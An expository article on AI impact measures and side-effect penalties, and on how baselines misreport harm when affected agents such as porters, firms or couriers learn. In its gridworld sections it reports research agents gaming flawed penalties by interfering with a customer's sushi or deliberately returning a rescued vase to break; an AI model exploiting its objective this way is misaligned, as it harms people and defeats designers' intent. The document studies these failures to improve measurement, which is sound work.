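# Measuring an AI's Impact on Agents That Learn and Adapt

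## Impact measures, baselines and agents that learn

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI system changes the world, or someone's prospects in it, relative to a baseline, which is usually the world in which the AI did nothing. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the second half of the 2010s because a designer can tell a machine what to achieve but cannot list everything it should leave alone along the way. A general penalty on impact might cover whatever the list leaves out.

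Comparing the world with the AI to the world without it is fairly simple when the AI acts only on objects, because objects don't learn. People, firms and other programs adapt to the AI, and would have learned different things without it. Most of the early work set this difficulty aside. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that existing work had studied one agent's effects on its environment, and that studying several agents requires knowing how each agent's side effects change the behaviour and rewards of the others.

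### States, actions, rewards and policies

A hospital robot carries clean linen from the basement laundry to a ward on the fourth floor. The *state* is a description of the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, whether the linen has arrived, which floor the lift is on and whether a porter is waiting for the lift. The robot's *actions* are moving, calling the lift and waiting. It earns points, called the *reward*, for a delivery. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, or for choosing among several actions with set probabilities.

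A Markov decision process combines these pieces with a table of transition probabilities. Each entry, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to find a policy that earns a high total discounted reward.

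Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that a Markov decision process is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities and reward distributions stay the same over time. This assumption is reasonable for lift machinery but much less so for porters.

### Penalising side effects

A side effect, in this literature, is a change to the world that the designer did not want and forgot to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two cases. A robot that must cross a room quickly will break a vase if the vase stands on the shortest path. A robot with orders to make an omelette will break eggs. Both changes are irreversible and only the broken vase is unwanted, so a flat ban on irreversible change would rule out omelettes at any reward. Krakovna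 and colleagues, then at DeepMind, subtract a penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is a measure of the deviation between them, and $\beta$ is a weight. Walking round the vase costs a little time, so a modest penalty is enough to bring it about. The omelette brings a large reward, which outweighs the penalty for the eggs.

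Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals fit this form, and that one can therefore argue about the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the side-effects literature this way, as a penalty on deviation from a baseline, often a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

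### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld, a simulated room of squares, to show a problem with this baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, nothing can bring back the starting state, and the impact measure penalizes the agent for this even though the customer caused it. The agent therefore scores higher if it knocks the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, in which an AI meddles with other agents to keep the world near the baseline.

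The experiment used tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated future reward for every action in every state. The team scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi room. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures, the score fell to 0. A cruder measure avoided this failure, but only by accident. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

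The *inaction baseline*, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in had the AI done nothing from the start. It removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too and the agent isn't penalized for the meal. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as taking a special no-op action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an inaction baseline in 2017, had meant a world in which nobody ever deployed the AI. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. For example, a porter would still have to get used to a robot that stands idle beside the lift all day.

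The inaction baseline has a fault of its own. In a second gridworld the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it creates a lasting deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step that follows. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the points, and putting it back on the belt to break. Undoing the effects of earlier actions to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here. Under the inaction baseline, a penalty that also covered reversible changes typically brought the score down to 0. A version that penalized only irreversible losses avoided this problem, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so left no penalty to offset.

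Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive to offset. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the AI had skipped only its latest action, written $s_t^{(t-1)}$. The agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and reversing the change later does not cancel that penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both the sushi room and the vase room.

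A comparison one step long misses delayed effects, however. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so the penalty is small. By the time it breaks, the baseline branches off from a world in which the vase was already on the belt, so it breaks there as well and the difference vanishes. *Inaction rollouts* repair this. The designer takes the actual state and the baseline state, simulates both forward with the AI doing nothing, and compares the two futures: the vase breaks in one and survives in the other. Turner and his co-authors compared the futures at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues weight all later moments, giving a state the value

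$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $V_x$ is the worth of a state by some yardstick $x$, and $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ idle steps.

### Measuring the deviation

The yardstick is a separate choice. A plain test of whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Two measures avoid this. The first is relative reachability:

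$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

It is the average loss, over all states $s$, in how easily the agent can reach $s$ from where it is compared with the baseline, where $R$ shrinks with the number of steps needed. The other is attainable utility:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

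It is the average absolute change in the reward the agent could collect by pursuing each goal in a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other goals.

Both formulas are about what the AI itself can do, which is why Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical. They leave out the porter's prospects, and his habits count only insofar as they change what the robot can reach or earn. Measuring the effect on the porter requires his own value function.

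According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), these measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require an observable state. But Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since used the same kind of penalty on language-model agents, with scores from a set of overseers in place of attainable utilities.

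Some problems with baselines arise even when nobody in the environment learns. Doing nothing can be dangerous. For a car on a winding road, the no-op baseline is a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, and doesn't cancel the penalty if the robot then closes the door and saves the vase. They conclude that no existing baseline allows desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it never penalizes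 the same action twice and doesn't penalize inaction.

Naiff and Goel note that offsetting can be harmless, as when an agent closes a door a minute after opening it. But reversing a change from long ago can do severe harm, because other agents may have made decisions that depend on it.

### What a learning agent adds

The customer in the sushi room eats whatever reaches the end of the belt, in every episode. A real customer who had twice lost dinner to a robot would sit somewhere else. The porter too will adjust to the linen robot, and to describe how, one has to keep three things apart that everyday speech runs together. His *action* is what he does on one occasion: this morning he took the stairs. His policy is the rule behind it, perhaps "stairs if the robot is at the lift, otherwise the lift". His *learning rule* is the process by which experience changes that policy. Hernandez-Leal and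 colleagues write it as a function from an agent's history of observations to a policy,

$$\tau : H^t \to \Pi,$$

where $H^t$ is the set of possible histories up to time $t$ and $\Pi$ the set of policies. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe the same thing as an update: the learning rule takes the parameters that fix the current policy and returns the parameters of the next one.

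An agent can respond to an AI without learning. A porter who always takes the stairs when he sees the robot by the lift is responding to the robot, but his policy stays the same. The classic example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Although this strategy is entirely reactive, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as stationary.

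Whoever builds the model partly decides where the policy stops and the learning rule starts. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues mention that one could just as well map histories directly to actions, which would make a lifetime of learning part of one very large policy. So an instruction such as "keep the porter's policy the same" has no definite meaning until someone has decided what counts as the policy.

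From the robot's side the porter is part of the environment, like the lift. Let $b$ stand for the porter's action and $\pi(b \mid s)$ for the probability that he takes it in state $s$. The transition probabilities that the robot experiences are an average over what he might do:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s, a, b)\, \pi(b \mid s).$$

*Best Possible Q-Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2023) gives this equation for any number of agents. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging to obtain each learner's effective transition probabilities.

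Some invented numbers show what the equation implies. Say that when the robot calls the lift, it comes within a minute with probability 0.9 if the porter takes the stairs and 0.2 if he takes the lift himself. At first he takes the lift on 30% of his runs. The robot then finds that a call succeeds with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

After some weeks of waiting behind a linen trolley, he takes the lift on only 10% of his runs, and the robot's figure becomes

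$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83.$$

Nobody has altered the lift, so $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ is unchanged and only $\pi$ is different. The result is *non-stationarity*, a change over time in the rules of the environment as one agent experiences them, here because another agent is learning. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that the transitions an agent sees can be non-stationary while the underlying environment is stationary. Lin and colleagues add that an agent's expected return can rise or fall because the others have updated their policies, even if the agent keeps its own policy and the rules of the game never change.

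If the porter had kept to one policy, even a random one, the sum would give a single fixed table. The robot would face an ordinary Markov decision process, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent methods suffice in that case. The inaction baseline would also be well defined, since one could start from the first state and apply the no-op row of the table $t$ times.

With a learner, the table changes at each stage. Computing $s_t^{(0)}$ requires the porter's policy at every step up to $t$. His policy at each step is $\tau$ applied to his history, which would be different without the robot. One could use the policies he actually developed while working beside the robot, the policy he had on the day it arrived, or the policies he would have learned on his own. Each choice gives a plausible baseline state, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Krakovna and colleagues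 could read off the outcome of doing nothing from a perfect model of their gridworlds, but a perfect model of the hospital would have to include how the porter learns.

The two worlds also differ at times when the robot is not in the porter's way. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the policies of interacting learners as a chain in which every agent updates after a fixed batch of experience. A change in the first batch alters the first update, which alters the behaviour in the next batch, and so on through every later policy. One delayed lift in the first week can therefore, in principle, affect what the porter does months later.

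Suppose the porter took the lift on 30 of every 100 runs when the robot arrived, and two months later he takes it on 10. Without the robot, he would by now have noticed that the lift is quick in the afternoons, and he would take it on 50. The robot has therefore reduced his lift use by 20 rides per 100 runs compared with his old habits, or by 40 compared with the habits he would have formed. The robot's behaviour is the same in both calculations. Should the baseline "without the AI" hold the other agent's habits fixed, or include what that agent would have learned?

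## Deciding what to hold fixed in the affected agent

Of the two figures for the porter, only 40 comes from treating him the same way in both worlds. The calculation that gives 20 allows him to learn with the robot but not without it, so it leaves out the quick afternoon lift he would have discovered anyway. A consistent comparison allows him the same freedom to change in both worlds. How much freedom to allow depends on the question, and there are four main choices.

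| What stays fixed | Question | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's actions | What does the AI do to someone who carries on exactly as he would have without it? | An accident too quick for any reaction |
| The agent's policy | What does it do to someone who reacts by the rule he already has? | A one-off surprise |
| The agent's learning rule, run for a stated time | How much difference has the AI made by then? | A deployment of months |
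| The agent's learning rule, run until the policy settles | How much difference does it make once everyone is used to it? | A permanent institution |

If the robot comes round a corner and knocks the tea out of the porter's hand, he has no time to react, so holding his actions fixed doesn't distort the measurement. If the robot breaks down in the lift one morning, the porter sees it and takes the stairs, as he always does when the lift is out. Holding his actions fixed would leave him waiting at the doors and overstate the harm. A frozen-policy comparison works well here because it lets his actions change while holding fixed his rule for choosing them, which one bad morning won't alter.

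Over a six-month trial, the porter's decision rule will change, so the comparison has to be adaptive, with the same learning rule running in the worlds with and without robots. The report should state when the effect was measured, since the effect at six weeks may differ from the effect at six months. If the hospital keeps its robots for good, the settled response matters more, because porters who join in later years will never have worked without robots, and how quickly their predecessors adjusted has little bearing on them.

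The comparisons also require different knowledge. Fixing the porter's actions requires only a record of what he does. Fixing his policy requires knowing his rule, including the parts he has never used. An adaptive comparison requires knowing how he learns. The settled response can sometimes be easier to find than the response at six months, because one may be able to work out where learning ends without knowing the path, as game theorists do when they look for an equilibrium.

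### Changes before and after agents choose their policies

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses equilibria in this way. Its *causal game* is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable is a chance event, an agent's decision or a payoff, and each has a *mechanism variable* that determines how it takes its value. The mechanism variable holds the probabilities for a chance event and the decision rule for a decision, which is the agent's policy at that point. Arrows between mechanism variables show that an agent chooses its rule based on other agents' rules and how the world works.

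A *rationality relation* describes how the agent picks. It takes the mechanism variables that the agent considers and returns the set of rules that the agent might adopt. If agents maximise their expected payoff, a rule $\pi_D$ for decision $D$ belongs to the set when

$$\pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat{\pi}_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{\pi}_D,\, \pi_{-D})}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}^i} U\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{U}^i$ contains the payoffs of agent $i$, who makes the decision, and $\pi_{-D}$ stands for all the other rules. When each agent has one decision, rules that satisfy every relation at once form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing their own rule alone.

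An *intervention* is a change from outside the game. A *post-policy* intervention sets an ordinary variable after the agents have chosen their rules. The rules stay the same, but the actions may differ because the rules receive different inputs. This is the frozen-policy comparison. A *pre-policy* intervention sets a mechanism variable, and the agents know about it and choose their rules afresh, which gives the settled response. One computes a post-policy effect by solving the game and then altering it, and a pre-policy effect by doing these steps in reverse. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose, not on the order of events, so a change made years ago is still post-policy for an agent who has never heard of it.

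Setting the agent's decision variable in the same framework also holds its actions fixed. The framework has no ready way to represent learning for a stated time, because a causal game goes straight from the old rules to the new ones. Hammond and colleagues leave dynamic settings to future work.

### The worker and the hiring firm

Their running example is a classic game about education as a signal. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Attending university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker.

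This game has three kinds of equilibrium. The table gives the worker's expected payoff in each, first when the worker chooses freely and then when someone forces the worker to attend.

| Equilibrium before the compulsion | Free choice | Compelled, hiring rule already set | Compelled, firm revises its rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody attends. The firm hires people without degrees and would hire a graduate with some probability $q$. | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
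| Hard workers attend half the time and lazy ones never. The firm hires every graduate and four in five of the others. | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone attends. The firm hires graduates and would hire at most three in five of any others. | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The hiring rule matters most when nobody attends university. The firm then never meets a graduate, so any value of $q$ suits it equally well. If $q$ is 0, the system rejects a worker who has to attend, and the worker's payoff is −1.5, the average cost of university. If $q$ is 1, the payoff is $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$. Hammond and colleagues list these two extremes, but any value of $q$ in between is possible too.

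A firm that knows about the compulsion can work out that a degree no longer carries any information about temperament. Hiring then brings it $(3-2)/2 = 0.5$ on average and rejecting brings −0.5, so it hires everyone and the worker gets 3.5. If a lottery instead sends a random half of workers to university, the firm again hires everyone, and the worker averages $5 - 0.75 = 4.25$.

An analyst can also hold the firm's action fixed. The firm hired the worker when nobody attended, and if that decision stands, the compelled worker gets 3.5, the same as after a full revision. The frozen-policy figure can be 5 points lower than both, so an analyst can't use it as a rough average of no response and a full response.

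### Reporting several equilibria

The game has three kinds of equilibrium, so there is no single effect to report. If the firm revises its rule, compulsion leaves the worker worse off by 1.5, 0.5 or 0, depending on which equilibrium held before. If the rule is already set, the loss can be as high as 6.5. We can still say that compulsion leaves the worker no better off in every equilibrium and worse off in some. Hammond and colleagues put "every" or "some" into their causal questions in this way, or else give upper and lower bounds. Reporting an average would require a probability for each equilibrium, which the game doesn't specify.

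Hammond and colleagues studied a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, to stop home insurers charging new and existing customers different prices. They modelled two insurers using market data from 2013 to 2018, and treated the ban as pre-policy because the insurers would know about it before setting their prices. Without the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244, a gap equal to the £38 cost of switching. With the ban, the larger insurer charges everyone £288 and the smaller one £250, because 28% of customers never switch and keeping prices high for them is profitable. The average customer loses about £29 in every equilibrium, although the regulator had expected customers to gain.

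The share of customers who switch has no such definite value, because those willing to switch are often indifferent. It can be 0, 28.8, 43.2 or 72% before the ban, and 0 or 43.2% after it. Hammond and colleagues get a fall of 14.4 percentage points by treating the equilibria on each side of the ban as equally likely. But if the market could go from any of the old equilibria to any of the new ones, the change could range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2.

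The paper describes two ways to narrow this down. The simpler one, which the paper uses, is to recompute every agent's rule after the intervention and ignore which equilibrium held before. The other is to keep every rule that the intervention could not have affected, which uses more of what one knows but takes more work.

### Agents who see different changes

News of a change often reaches some people and not others. Ward staff may be briefed about the robots, while an agency porter learns of them only when he sees one in a corridor. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework so that each agent adapts only to the interventions it can see. They arrange the changes in a sequence and solve the game at each stage. Agents who will see no further changes keep their current rules, and the calculation continues with the rest. The sequence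 can include undoing a change, which covers people who respond to an announced change that never takes effect.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −5. Both defect, for a total of −4. A designer now raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0 each but tells only Alice. She believes there are two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she picks between her two options at random while Bob still defects, the expected total is

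$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2-2) = -4.5.$$

The reward has made the pair worse off. If neither had known about it, the total would have stayed at −4. If both had known, they could have settled on a total of 0 or −4. The partly informed case falls outside that range, so one can't estimate it by interpolating between the two simpler cases. The exact figure depends on Alice's coin toss.

### The Lucas critique

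Economists met the frozen-policy problem in the 1970s, when they used statistical models to predict what government policies would do. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote the standard model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy (a tax rate, for instance), $\varepsilon$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put in new values of $x$ and kept $\theta$. But $\theta$ summarises how households and firms make decisions, and those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government follows a rule with parameters $\lambda$, then $\theta$ is a function of $\lambda$, and a new rule changes it. To keep $\theta$ is to make a frozen-policy comparison for a change that people will have time to learn about.

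Lucas worked out how large the error could be for an investment tax credit, a tax cut for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies as if firms took every tax change to be permanent. A firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has a reason to buy now. Let $q$ be the chance that the credit appears next year if it is absent this year, and $p$ the chance that it continues if it is present. Switching it on then raises the amount of capital that firms want in proportion to

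$$1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta),$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital, 0.14 a year, and $\delta$ is the rate at which equipment wears out, 0.15 a year. A credit that is rare but permanent once it arrives ($q=0$, $p=1$) gives 0.29. One that comes often and never lasts ($q=1$, $p=0$) gives 1.99, about 7 times as much. A more realistic credit, absent for five years on average and then present for one, gives 1.31, or about 4.5 times the standard estimate. Lucas noted that these ratios assume firms adjust fully within a year, and that the second would probably be somewhat smaller in a better model of the delays.

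He expected most, but not all, adaptation to be slow. When a government announces that an income tax surcharge is temporary, people immediately change how much of their remaining income they spend. For the same reason, a hospital that announces its robots in advance may need an adaptive comparison from the first day.

### Three levels of response

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, measured how often a richer account of the response reverses a verdict. They study a self-improving agent, which repeatedly proposes a new policy $\pi'$ to replace its current policy $\pi$. Write $V(\pi', \pi)$ for the value that the agent obtains from policy $\pi'$ in a world that still responds as it did to $\pi$, and $V_R(\pi)$ for the value of $\pi$ once the other agents have adapted to it in some way $R$. The gain from the replacement then has three versions:

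$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct gain} &= V(\pi', \pi) - V(\pi, \pi),\\
\text{actor gain} &= V(\pi', \pi') - V(\pi, \pi),\\
\text{strategic gain} &= V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes. At the direct level, the other cars stay on the paths they took under the old policy. At the actor level, they brake or swerve according to their existing rules, and at the strategic level, their drivers change those rules. These three levels correspond roughly to fixed actions, a frozen policy and an adaptive comparison. $R$ can stand for a few steps of learning or for a full best response. $V$ here is the self-improving agent's own value function, so measuring the impact on another driver would mean replacing $V$ with that driver's value function.

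In a controlled simulation with opponents that adapt, going from the actor level to the strategic level lowered the estimated gain by 0.024 on average, and about 95% of the updates that had looked like improvements turned out to be losses. In Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker used in research, 2.5% of the updates that a quick test scored as improvements were losses when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% were losses when they had eight. In 51 of 90 other decisions, drawn from two kinds of poker and a suite of multi-agent games called Melting Pot, none of the updates that scored best on the quick test were among those that did best after deployment.

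A simpler comparison is sometimes good enough. Wang and colleagues prove that if the simpler estimates are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and the best option leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$, the option ranked first by those estimates is the best one. A designer can therefore keep the more demanding tests for close decisions. In a driving simulator with eight candidate updates and a budget of four demanding tests, a method that used this principle to choose which candidates to test cut the average loss from a wrong choice to 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread at random. Two earlier sets of driving runs had shown no clear advantage at their main budget. All of these experiments were simulated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their three levels leave out some ways a world can respond.

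### Does a settled response assume too much rationality?

Treating the settled response as a Nash equilibrium means assuming that agents know how the game works, know one another's rules and never make a mistake. Few porters compute a best response to a robot, and causal games can relax these assumptions. Hammond and colleagues point out that a rationality relation can admit any rule whose expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which suits an agent that stops looking once it has found something good enough.

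The drawback is a wider set of answers. If the firm that knows about compulsory university hires graduates with probability $h$, it falls short of its best possible payoff by $1-h$, and the worker gets $5h - 1.5$. A firm that tolerates a shortfall of 0.2 might hire as few as 80% of graduates, so the worker's payoff could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. A firm that tolerates a shortfall of 1 might hire any share of graduates, so the range is −1.5 to 3.5, the same as when the firm doesn't know about the compulsion.

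Lucas answered the charge that he credited people with unnatural powers of insight by saying that his argument requires only a rule that has become familiar enough for the people affected and the analyst to share a view of it. Without such a rule, he thought the response was unpredictable, and he doubted that anyone could work out what firms had expected of the American tax credit of 1962, which was new at the time. This is a good defence of the settled response for an old and stable tax code, but a much weaker one for an AI system that its developer changes every few months.

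Some econometricians object that in an economy with frequent, unforeseeable shifts, sensible people may adopt simple forecasting rules and keep them whatever the government does. A frozen-policy comparison would then be accurate even in the long run. That is possible for some porters too, but one would have to check, because a frozen policy is also an assumption about rationality, namely that the agent learns nothing. The Leduc opponents needed only eight steps of adaptation to turn half of the apparent improvements into losses, and that result doesn't depend on anyone reaching an equilibrium.

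For a deployment of months, it is usually better to run a stated learning rule for a stated time. The rule may be wrong, but one can compare its predictions with what the porter is doing after six weeks and correct the rule. The settled response is still a useful estimate of how he will eventually behave, provided it is reported as a range, along with the degree of rationality it assumes.

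## How the standard baselines misreport when the affected agent learns

When a learner is simple enough, one can run its learning rule by hand and check each baseline against the answer. Consider a small courier firm that sends one van across town every day. On the main road the courier earns 20 a day, or 8 if a fleet of AI-driven vehicles also uses the road. On the back road it earns 13 whatever the fleet does. It keeps an estimate of what each road pays, starting at 20 and 13, and takes the road with the higher estimate. After each trip it moves the estimate $Q$ for the road it used halfway to the day's earnings $r$:

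$$Q \leftarrow Q + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - Q).$$

The estimate for the other road stays the same.

Traffic researchers model human drivers in much the same way. In *Social impact of CAVs*, a study of connected autonomous vehicles, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) call this kind of averaging the most popular account of how drivers adjust their routes from day to day. Unlike the courier, the drivers in their model also choose with some randomness.

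The fleet now arrives and stays for 30 days. On day 1 the courier takes the main road, earns 8 and lowers its estimate to 14. That is still more than the 13 it would earn on the back road, so it takes the main road again on day 2, earns another 8 and lowers the estimate to 11. On day 3 it switches to the back road and stays there. Over the 30 days it earns $8 + 8 + 28 \times 13 = 380$. Without the fleet it would have earned $30 \times 20 = 600$, so the fleet has cost the courier 220.

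Freezing the courier's policy from the start gives a much larger figure, 360, because a courier that never leaves the main road loses 12 a day for 30 days. This attributes to the fleet 28 days of congestion losses that the real courier avoided.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each day of driving with a day off. Catching delayed effects requires rollouts, which simulate both futures with the fleet off the road from the next day onwards. The designer must decide whether the simulated courier keeps the policy it had that morning or goes on learning during the rollout.

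| Day | Main-road estimate that morning | Road taken | Earnings | Stepwise loss, policy frozen | Stepwise loss, courier learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | Main | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | Main | 8 | 12 | 208 |
| 3 to 30 | 11 | Back | 13 a day | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 380 | 24 | 220 |

With the policy frozen, the courier's measured loss from the fleet is 12 on each of the first two days and zero afterwards, because by then the courier has left the main road. The total of 24 omits the 7 a day that the courier loses by taking the back road instead, or 196 over 28 days.

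Letting the courier learn inside the rollouts recovers that 196 and counts all of it on day 2. If the fleet drives on day 2 and then stops, the courier earns 8 that day and 13 on each of the remaining 28, for a total of 372. If the fleet stays away from day 2 on, the courier stays on the main road because of its estimate of 14 and earns 20 a day for 29 days, for a total of 580, which is 208 more.

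### Why the daily losses add up

Let $W_t$ be the courier's earnings over the whole month if the fleet drives up to and including day $t$ and then stays off the road. Then $W_0 = 600$, $W_1 = 588$, and every later value is 380. The loss for day $t$ is $W_{t-1} - W_t$. The future in which the fleet drives today and then stops is also tomorrow's baseline, so each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

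$$\sum_{t=1}^{30} (W_{t-1} - W_t) = W_0 - W_{30} = 600 - 380 = 220.$$

Day 2 is assigned nearly all of the loss because it takes the courier's estimate below 13. The fleet did nothing worse that day than on day 1. Had it driven only on day 2, the estimate would have dropped from 20 to 14, the courier would have returned the next morning, and the loss would have been 12. The figure of 208 therefore also depends on day 1, and on exactly how much the back road pays. If that road paid 15, the courier would switch after a single bad day, and the entire loss, which would be 157, would be assigned to day 1.

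The monthly total is a sound measure of the fleet's effect on the courier, but the daily figures are fragile. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem in general form. In an environment that is very sensitive to small changes, even ordinary actions produce large deviations from the baseline, and a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may stop the AI from acting at all. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances the AI did not cause. For the courier, that would mean averaging over good and bad traffic days, which would spread the large loss over the several days on which a switch might happen.

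### After the fleet leaves

Suppose the fleet leaves after day 30. The main road is clear again and would pay 20, but the courier's estimate is still 11, so it keeps taking the back road for 13. One trip on the clear road would raise the estimate to $(11 + 20)/2 = 15.5$, and the courier would then stay on the main road. Until it makes that trip, it loses 7 a day, so over the next 30 days the total loss rises from 220 to 430.

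The fleet's last 28 days on the road made no difference to the courier, since $W_2$ and $W_{30}$ are both 380.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the hot stove effect. A learner that avoids options that look bad will correct an overestimate, because it keeps using that option, but will not correct an underestimate. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to learners that only use the bad-looking option less often. Occasional experiments reduce the damage but do not eliminate it. If the courier had a 1 in 20 chance each day of trying the main road, it would spend an average of 19 more days on the back road after the fleet left, at a total cost of 133.

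### Frozen policies can give the wrong sign

In the courier's case, freezing the policy from the start overstates the harm. If the back road instead pays 22 a day and the courier has never found out, the fleet still drives the courier off the main road on day 3, but the courier then earns 22 a day. The courier's total is $16 + 28 \times 22 = 632$, so the fleet has made the courier better off by 32. Freezing the policy from the start still gives a loss of 360, and the stepwise baseline with a frozen policy still gives a loss of 24. With learning in the rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives a loss of 12 on day 1 and a gain of 44 on day 2, which add up to the correct gain of 32.

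Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a London Underground strike that forced many commuters to try new routes. A significant fraction of commuters had not been using their best route, and the strike had a lasting effect on behaviour and made the network more efficient. A measure that held commuters' habits fixed would have recorded only the disruption.

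Traffic simulations have produced errors in the other direction. In *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025), two of the algorithms used to train an AI fleet shortened journeys for everyone when the human drivers did not adapt. When the humans did adapt, only the AI vehicles still gained. A frozen-policy comparison would therefore have shown a benefit to human drivers that disappears once they adapt.

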